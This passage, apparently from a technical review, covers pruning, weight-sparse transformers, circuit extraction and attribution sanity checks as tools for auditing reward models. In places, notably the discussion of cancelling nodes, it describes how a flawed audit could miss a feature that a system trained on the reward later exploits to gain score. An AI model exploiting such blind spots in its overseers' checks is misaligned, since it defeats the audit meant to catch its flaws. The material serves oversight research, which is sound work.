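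Something similar could happen in a reward model if pruning removed its ability to judge a small group of prompts, such as those in a rare language. Its average accuracy would barely change, and the auditor would conclude that features important only for those prompts had no effect on the score. The auditor could guard against this by comparing the pruned and dense models' scores separately for each kind of prompt. The auditor could still use the pruned copy to choose which features to test, but would have to run the tests on the dense model.

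### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

A pruned network might still be useful if it made its decisions more simply. Its weights do look more organized. Zhang sorted the units of each feedforward block into 12 groups, with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly the real weights separate into groups than shuffled weights do.

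Wanda pruning to 70% sparsity raised the gap from 0.27 to 0.54, and pruning to 90% raised it to 1.03. The gap stayed at 0.27 in the finetuned dense model, so finetuning didn't cause the increase. Most of the increase came from the mask. When Zhang shuffled the surviving weights only among the surviving positions, the 70% sparse model's gap was 0.33.

Zhang looked for class circuits to find out whether decisions became simpler too. The model has 74,160 nodes, which are activations at eight places in each of its 12 blocks. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that can reproduce the model's decision on whether an image belongs to one class, with every other node held at its average value. The search penalises each node it keeps. It trains the circuit to match the model's own decisions, because a circuit trained on the correct labels can learn rules the model doesn't use.

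The sizes of such circuits are hard to compare, partly because of LayerNorm, a standard operation that divides activations by their overall scale. Suppose the scale is normally 2, and holding most nodes at their averages reduces it to 0.5. LayerNorm then divides by 0.5 instead of 2, which makes the remaining signals four times as strong. A few nodes can then have the effect of many, so the circuit looks smaller than it should. Zhang's LayerNorm clamp divides by the full model's scale or the current one, whichever is larger, so here it would still divide by 2.

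Circuits also look smaller if they reproduce their model less accurately. Zhang therefore compared them at matched fidelity, using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the circuit and model agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If a model assigns 20 of 100 images to a class and its circuit assigns none, they agree on 80% of the images, but kappa is zero. For each class, Zhang trimmed every model's circuit to the lowest kappa that any of them had reached. The original model's alligator circuit went from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8% this way.

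The original model's circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. Circuits in the four models pruned with Wanda were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points (about 420 to 620 nodes), and all four differences were statistically clear. In a separate comparison with the finetuned dense model, finetuning alone added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged the circuits most, by 2.12 points.

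The pruned circuits were much simpler by weight count, with about a third as many weights as the original circuits at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning had removed weights everywhere, and the circuits contained at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before (24–25%, compared with 23%). The circuits of different classes also overlapped at least as much as before.

The evidence that pruning didn't shrink the circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarged them. When a random tenth of the nodes were held at their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse models kept about half of theirs, and the 90% sparse models kept almost none. Pruned models may therefore need more nodes in their circuits partly because this kind of ablation harms them more. When Zhang instead gave the nodes outside the circuit their values from different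 images, the distilled 70% sparse model still had larger circuits than the original, but the 90% sparse one no longer clearly did. Without the LayerNorm clamp, the pruned models' circuits looked slightly smaller than the original's, but the difference wasn't statistically clear.

Zhang tested only pruning after training. Gao and colleagues kept their language models sparse during training, and those models did have much smaller circuits than dense ones. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that formed in a dense network.

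### Restoring the removed weights

To check whether the circuits were an artefact of the search, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% without finetuning, then restored some of the removed weights, one class at a time. One condition restored weights inside the class's circuit from the original dense model. Two controls restored the same number of weights inside other classes' circuits or among random nodes. A third restored about as many weights from outside the circuit, in the same layers and with similar pruning scores.

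Restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Zhang measured damage as the total fall in the log-probability of the correct class across 100 classes. No other condition undid more than 42%. In a stricter version with exactly equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, restoring the weights inside undid 94% of the damage from Wanda, compared with 8% for those outside. The alligator class returned to 92% accuracy when its own circuit was restored.

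So the dense circuits locate what each class depends on. Both pruning methods had ranked the restored weights among the least important 70%, yet removing them did most of the harm. An auditor who assumed the dense model didn't use the connections missing from the pruned copy would have been wrong.

However, the circuits can't replace a short list of features. Zhang restored about three million weights for each class on average, and the circuits consist of internal nodes, which an auditor can't read the way one reads "answer length". Two searches with the same training order also found circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both. Zhang therefore compares the sizes of circuits, not which nodes they contain.

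### Single units and autoencoder features

Frankle and Bau (2019) had reached a similar conclusion about single units in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, which examined 2,048 units of ResNet-50, another image classifier. They counted a unit as interpretable if it responded strongly to image regions that overlapped enough with a labelled concept, such as a colour or an object. Pruning did not change the number of interpretable units until less than about 17% of the weights were left, when it also began to reduce accuracy.

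Units didn't always keep their meanings after pruning. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before, so only about 56% of the original labels still applied. Frankle and Bau reset the weights to an early point in training and retrained the network after each round of pruning, so retraining could account for many of the changes. They didn't retrain a dense network in the same way for comparison.

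Zhang's results show how much a dense control can matter. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, important units in a late layer of the original DeiT-III scored 0.853 at distinguishing their class from others. The score was 0.791 after pruning to 70% and finetuning, and 0.773 after finetuning the dense model without pruning. Without the dense control, the pruned model's lower score could be mistaken for damage from pruning.

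Auditors who study a model's internal features often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. An auditor might hope to reuse an autoencoder made for the dense model on its pruned copy. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, show that this works as long as pruning changes the activations only a little. They measure the change by the perturbation energy,

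$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W\,x \rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in a layer's weights and $x$ is the layer's input. If $E$ is the autoencoder's mean squared error in reconstructing the activations, their bound amounts to

$$\sqrt{E_{\text{after}}} \le \sqrt{E_{\text{before}}} + (1 + L)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the autoencoder's output can change with its input. A small perturbation energy therefore guarantees that reconstruction stays nearly as good as before, though a large one doesn't guarantee failure.

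Magnitude pruning does badly by this measure because it ignores the size of the inputs, which is also why it would remove the small weight on a raw word count. Wanda accounts for input size, and SparseGPT, a third method, also accounts for correlations between inputs.

Gupte and colleagues tested all three methods on four language models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. Magnitude pruning damaged the autoencoders most, and the middle layers were the most sensitive under every method. Individual features can stop responding to their concepts while average reconstruction stays good, so a good average wasn't enough to show that an autoencoder was still valid. Gupte and colleagues didn't retrain the models after pruning, so an auditor who receives a pruned and finetuned reward model would have to check the autoencoder again.

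## Weight-sparse language models and their circuits

A reward model for a simulated robot may receive forward speed as one of its inputs, so a connection map can list it. A reward model for text receives only tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A map of its first layer could show that the token "wonderful" doesn't affect the score, but not whether flattery or length raises it, because the network computes those features internally from many tokens. To find that out, an auditor has to read the circuits that carry signals from the tokens to the score.

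This is very hard in a dense network. Gao and colleagues tried to make it feasible by using sparse weights throughout the network. Their models predict the next token of Python code rather than score answers, but reward models for text usually have the same transformer architecture.

### Training with few connections

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each place in the list is called a channel. Some layers contain ordinary neurons, and others contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. An attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each earlier token. It then averages the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match the query.

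After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share of weights they kept from all of them to as few as one in 1,000. The zeroed weights still received gradients and could become nonzero again, much as they can in RigL.

In these models, a weight of exactly zero is weaker evidence of independence than it is in the first layer of a simple network. Before a layer uses the list of channels, the model divides each channel by the list's overall size (RMSNorm, a close relative of LayerNorm), so changing one channel slightly changes all the others, whatever the weights. The models also have a dense table that links the latest token directly to the predicted next one. An auditor can trace the main routes through the nonzero weights, but the output may still depend on something that none of those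 routes connects to it.

### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two completions. In one, it has to choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and the nonzero weights between them. The search learns a mask over the nodes, penalising both task errors and the number of nodes kept. The same mask applies to every prompt and token.

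Any such search has to replace the activations of the deleted nodes. Zero ablation sets them to zero, while mean ablation fixes each one at its average over the training text. If a node is usually at 5 and rises to 6 inside a string, mean ablation removes the rise. Zero ablation also removes the 5, which later layers may need in order to work normally. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and stopped at a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right completion.

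The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the full model needed them. These nodes were also enough for the task when the others stayed at their averages.

### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings is simple enough to describe completely:

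1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the last token, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

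The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections, so 32 play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task. That would help in an audit, because an auditor who already knew which features to test for would have less need to read the weights.

Gao and colleagues are less optimistic about the circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. They think it would be hard to trace without data from the task. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The six channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the published description have another 1,217.

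Understanding the circuit did let them predict mistakes. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Ten tokens into a nested list, with two brackets open, the average is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a flat list. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. An extra open bracket earlier in the text should make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one.

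Both predictions were right. When a code comment contained an unmatched bracket, the model closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one. The full model, with no nodes deleted, closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and dense models of similar ability also made this mistake. These correct predictions are better evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the original task, because they concern the full model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

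The bracket counter also shows that a model can depend on length even when no node in its circuit represents length. Its answer changes with the length of the list because the head takes an average. A reward model could depend on the length of an answer in the same way, and an auditor who looked for a "length" node would not find one.

### Cost, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when zeros are scattered through the blocks. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists both problems.

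Gao and colleagues' long-term aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In a comment on their posted summary, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for "high-level goals and principles". A circuit for judging whether an answer is helpful is probably closer to those than to one for matching quotation marks.

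Since developers are unlikely to deploy such expensive models, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge at every layer. Each bridge has one map that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and another that converts them back. Training also includes mixed runs, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest. These runs are trained to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

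In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to the value it would have for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

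These tests show that a feature in the sparse model can correspond to something that affects the dense model's output. The dense model may still have other ways of doing the task, which an auditor would need to rule out before clearing a feature.

Without a bridge, there is little reason to expect a sparse model's circuits to match a dense model's. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models on short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. To compare circuits from a dense model with circuits from a 75% sparse one, they grouped connections by layer and type, took each circuit's top ten groups, and divided the number of shared groups by the number that appeared in at least one list. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selection.

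For attention heads, the overlap was 0.666, but this high figure came mostly from how ties were broken. Many heads had tied scores, and the selection rule took whichever came first in the models' numbering. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

### Are the circuits faithful?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation doesn't fully establish faithfulness. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test, which turns an explanation into claims about which activations can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour. If a node is irrelevant according to the explanation, swapping in its value from any other text should leave the behaviour unchanged. If a neuron only records that a quotation mark is double, its values from any two double-quoted strings should be interchangeable.

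The circuits pass only in part. Gao and colleagues found the test much harder to pass when they gave the irrelevant nodes random values instead of averages, and swapping supposedly interchangeable values worked for only some of the tasks. They defend using averages, or mean ablation, by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it, so the method is unlikely to make circuits look simpler than they are.

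That isn't a good argument here, because the search tries many combinations of deleted nodes and keeps the ones that work, including any in which the unnatural activations happen to help. It would be a good argument for a circuit chosen before testing.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives evidence that this happens. Drori trained small two-layer models on children's stories and largely reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, though the difference was less.

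Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. In the normal task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense task, the right answer is "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The normal task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size carries some information. But an auditor who found the 30-node circuit could wrongly conclude that the model had learned the nonsense rule.

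Even on sensible tasks, parts of the network behaved differently once the search had deleted the rest:

| Part | In the full model | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head, pronoun task | Attends strongly to the name | Attends equally to every token |
| First-layer node, task with two names | Positive for male names | Negative for female names |
| Second-layer node, question task | Doesn't separate questions from statements | Negative for questions, near zero otherwise |

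The second row is the mildest case, because the node distinguishes male from female names in both the circuit and the full model. The third is worse, because an auditor who looked only at the circuit would label the node a question detector, which it isn't in the full model.

### A rule the model does not use

Drori's most worrying result for an audit concerns prompts with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Every prompt used for the search had one male and one female name, so the rules "use the first name's gender" and "use the opposite of the second name's gender" fit equally well.

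Prompts with two names of the same gender show which rule is being used. The full model was right on 81% of them, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached a good enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second rule.

The same thing could happen with a reward model. Suppose an auditor searches for a circuit using pairs of answers in which the better answer is always longer. Even if the model judges correctness, the search could return a circuit that measures length, which would be a false alarm. The search could also return a circuit that checks correctness when the model mostly rewards length, and the auditor would miss the flaw. Repeating the search would help only if the runs returned different circuits.

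Drori notes that these results are evidence against the method of extracting circuits but provide little evidence about sparse training itself. The sparse weights are still the model's real weights, and a better search might find the circuits the model uses.

### Why deleting nodes can mislead

LayerNorm causes only part of the problem. As in Zhang's image classifiers, it amplifies the few signals that remain after the search deletes the other nodes, so a circuit can look smaller than it should. When Drori froze LayerNorm's scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed for a given loss became much larger. On the two-name task, freezing made the larger model's circuits behave more like the full model on same-gender prompts, but it had the opposite effect in a smaller model.

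The choice of ablation may also be part of the explanation. Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later concluded that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. A reply to the post reported the opposite, that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Neither method is known to give the right size in general.

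Another reply to Drori described how the effects of deleted nodes can cancel. Suppose node A adds 3 to an answer's score and node B subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can treat both as irrelevant. Deleting only B raises the score by 3 and shows that both matter. In a large network, a search can delete nodes whose effects cancel in whatever way suits the task. If a system trained on the reward later learned to write text that activates A but not B, it would gain 3 points from a node that had been ruled irrelevant in the audit.

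The reply's remedy is to delete different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or by an adversary that looks for the most damaging subset. A faithful circuit should keep working no matter which of these supposedly irrelevant nodes are deleted. The adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. One option is to make it delete the same subset for a whole batch of texts.

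In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method for dense models. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They trained the pieces so that most can be removed on any one text, even when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded ones to remove. The finished model used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token.

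Randomly removing pieces the explanation treated as unneeded raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. An adversary that improved its choice of what to remove over 20 steps shifted the predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. With 160 steps, the shift was 25.3, so the explanation failed completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but it isn't clear how strong an adversary a faithful explanation should survive. No published study appears to have tried this test on the circuits of weight-sparse models.

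Other kinds of sparse model need it too. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model with dense weights in which only eight neurons per layer are active for each token. On 15 example prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's prediction. They tested the circuits by setting all neurons outside them to zero, so the same cancellations could make these circuits look smaller than they are.

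### What single weights do

Circuits also leave out whatever their parts do on other tasks. An auditor would like to know when a given weight matters across all the text a model meets. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this question:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
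2. Show those places to another language model, which writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is a digit".
3. Score each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule holds, and then only where it doesn't.

Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001, recovering 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold instead lowers the loss to 2.008, recovering 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

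The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, a rule had to do reliably well across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the strictest rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The rate was higher for weights with large effects, roughly a quarter in the sparse models. An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the figures for a single new text. The stricter test makes the advantage of sparse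 models clearer, but it leaves at least 85% of their nonzero weights unexplained.

Some of those weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express. One weight in the quote-closing circuit matters only inside an open string. The best rule for it scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to up to eight earlier tokens. Few of the rules used more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none tracked anything across a whole text. A weight that helps a reward model measure length or flattery would probably count as uninterpretable for this reason.

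Looking at single weights can still correct a misleading label. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seemed to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its strongest input weights responded to those verbs, but others suppressed the neuron on verbs of thought or responded to punctuation. An auditor who knew only the neuron's label would miss the suppression and the response to punctuation.

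Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim state that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. They tested the rules only on text like the training data, so an auditor would want to know whether the rules still hold on the unusual answers that a system writes once it is training against the reward. Removing one weight at a time can also make important weights look unimportant, because if two weights do the same job, removing either one alone may have little effect.

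### Large weights that do harm

The size of a connection is also an unreliable guide in language models. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a dense one-layer model in which 4,096 possible tokens share a list of only 256 numbers. Because the model can't represent every token separately, a useful link between one pair of tokens creates accidental links between others. Turner and colleagues call these accidental links interference weights if they are useless or harmful.

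To find them, they multiplied the model's matrices together to get the direct effect of each component on every other. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights". They then measured how much each one changes the model's predictions and, for a sample, whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions", as in "institutions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it.

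Another feature responds to line breaks in code. A token's position in the text has little net effect on this feature, even though the feature's largest positive incoming weights all come from positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with the opposite sign, and the two effects nearly cancel. An auditor who ranked inputs by weight would put position at the top and the line-break token far down.

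Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, although the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were also among its most helpful. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, while removing the smallest ones to reach the same sparsity raised it far more.

The remaining weights were still too many to read. Nearly half of a random sample helped the model on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 90% of the total benefit comes from 2.4% of the virtual weights, which is still about eight million weights in a one-layer model. They suspect that progress depends on finding better components to connect, because even a better ranking of these weights would leave too many. No one appears to have measured how many of the surviving connections in weight-sparse models are interference.

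### The missing reward model

There appears to be no published weight-sparse reward model for text. The closest work, such as *SparseRM* (2025) and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), builds reward models on sparse autoencoders, which leave the language model's weights dense.

Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a sparse model to a dense one on a single narrow kind of text, such as refusals, to save computation. A first experiment on a reward model could use answers to grade-school maths questions, because researchers can vary correctness and length separately. They could search for circuits on pairs in which the correct answer is longer, then check whether the circuits and the full reward model rank the answers the same way when the correct answer is shorter. They could also plant a known length bias in one of two otherwise identical reward models and check whether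 the circuits reveal it.

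## Tests of attribution methods and what they imply for connection maps

A connection map gives each input feature one score for the whole model, so it is a kind of attribution. Researchers have tested other attribution methods far more thoroughly, especially heat maps that mark the most important pixels of an image or words of a text. Some heat maps that looked convincing barely depended on what the model had learned. Auditors can adapt the tests that revealed this for use on connection maps.

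### Faithful or only plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Researchers often confuse the two. As a warning, they give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

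An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning, but it would help people make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible.

They therefore exclude people's opinions of an explanation from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude correct labels, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may point to the wrong features. Much of the evidence for connection maps doesn't meet this standard. Surviving weights in the middle of a digit look right to people, and the experiments with planted noise test whether connections go to the inputs that should matter. A faithful map of a badly trained reward model would fail both tests.

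Developers sometimes present sparse networks as interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any such claim as unproven until the model's explanations pass the same tests as explanations of other models. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since it has to simplify the model. Instead, they want researchers to measure whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. Researchers still haven't agreed on a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that existing tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so an auditor should run more than one.

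### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the trained model at all:

1. Compute a heat map for a trained image classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones and compute the heat map again. Do the same for the next layer down, and so on until the whole network is random.
3. Compare each new heat map with the original, for example by the rank correlation between their pixels.

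Simple gradients passed because their heat maps changed as the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed because its heat maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like those of the methods that failed.

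In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a heat map hardly differs between this network and one trained on the true labels, it can't explain anything about the relationship between images and labels. Gradients passed this test too.

Input strength would fail the layer-by-layer test because it uses only the first layer's weights. Randomising all the later layers would make a reward model's scores meaningless but leave the connection map unchanged. Only an empty column would keep its meaning, since that input still couldn't affect the scores. Path magnitude would change as each layer was randomised.

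The outcome of the label test is uncertain because QuickSelection found the useful features in Madelon without labels. A reward model trained on random preferences might also give high input strength to features that are merely correlated with one another.

Both tests have become standard, but their results depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because its heat map for the trained network marked the relevant object in a way that the map for a random network didn't. In an ordinary photograph, the heat map may highlight the main object whether or not the network is trained. Handwritten digits are too easy a test of connection maps for a similar reason.

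### Removing features, with and without retraining

A deletion curve tests a ranking of features by removing the top ones a few at a time and recording how far the model's confidence or accuracy falls. A steep fall is supposed to show that the top-ranked features are the ones the model uses. But as in other ablation tests, altering the inputs may itself lower confidence or accuracy, whichever features are removed.

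Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was evidently still there, so the original classifier must have failed mainly because the altered photographs were so unlike the ones it was trained on.

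Their alternative is to remove pixels and retrain the classifier. For each attribution method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trained five new classifiers on the altered images, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random pixels. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squares of the gradients, and the other takes their variance.

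Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 4 informative features out of 16 and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

Retraining has a different problem, which feature-selection benchmarks share, because the new model may use different features from the one under audit. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) shows that a ranking can score better on the test while carrying less information about the model. The proof uses two features, which for a reward model could be correctness and tone. Suppose people always prefer the correct answer, and an answer's tone is unrelated to whether it is correct. Suppose also that half of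 a developer's reward models use correctness and the other half use tone because they were trained badly.

A faithful method would select the feature that each model uses. Removing tone and retraining does no harm, because the new model can learn correctness instead, so the faithful method scores well only on models that use correctness. A method that always selects correctness scores well on every model, but an auditor couldn't use it to find out which feature a particular model uses.

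Song and colleagues found the same weakness with image classifiers. Blurring a heat map can't add information about the model, yet blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing one solid block takes away more useful information than removing scattered pixels, because a scattered pixel's neighbours often show the same thing. Classifiers retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Blurring still improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce its biases.

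For an audit, deleting a feature in the original reward model is a better test than retraining without it, provided the altered inputs are realistic. For a 300-word answer, replacing the word count with that of another real answer is more realistic than setting it to zero. A drop in the score on a strange input can still matter, because a system trained on the reward may produce strange outputs. Retraining is better for finding proxies, since it shows what a model could still work out without the feature.

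### A theorem about attributions

Some attribution methods come with mathematical properties that make them look safer. Two of the most popular, integrated gradients and SHAP, are complete. For an input $x$ and a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs, the scores $\phi_j$ of the features add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X),$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. They are also linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

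*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties don't help an auditor work out how the output responds to a feature. For any two responses near $x$, such as staying flat and rising, any rule that uses the attribution to tell them apart has a guaranteed success rate for each response, and the two rates add up to at most 1. A coin toss also reaches a total of 1, with a rate of one half for each response.

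The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around $x$, that the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave differently outside that range, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

Suppose a model with one feature computes $f(x) = x^2 - x$, the baseline is 0, and the input is 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0) = 0$, the same as for a model that never uses the feature. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.11. With $f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$, the attribution is −0.25, but raising $x$ from 1 still raises the output.

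The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real images and tables of data. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, could do better on simple tables, but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature directly and running the model many times.

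As stated, the theorem doesn't cover connection maps. It is about attributions for a particular input relative to a baseline, and a connection map uses neither. Input strengths aren't complete either, because they don't add up to any change in the score. But a simpler argument leads to much the same conclusion. Take a reward model with one hidden unit,

$$r = c\,f(0.5\,x),$$

where $f$ is now the ReLU. The input strength is 0.5 whatever the value of $c$. For positive $x$, the score rises with $x$ if $c = 2$, falls if $c = -2$ and stays the same if $c = 0$. An auditor who had only the connection map couldn't distinguish between these models.

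Neither argument applies to an empty column, because the output then cannot change with that input, whatever the later weights are. The class of possible models is too narrow for the theorem to hold. A SHAP score of zero does not rule out dependence on the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that treated scores close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

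### The dispute over attention

Before connection maps, many researchers used a model's own attention weights to judge which words in a text mattered. These weights set how much each position contributes when an attention layer averages information across the text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this use of the weights on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. The networks ran in both directions, so the internal state at each word could carry information about all the others.

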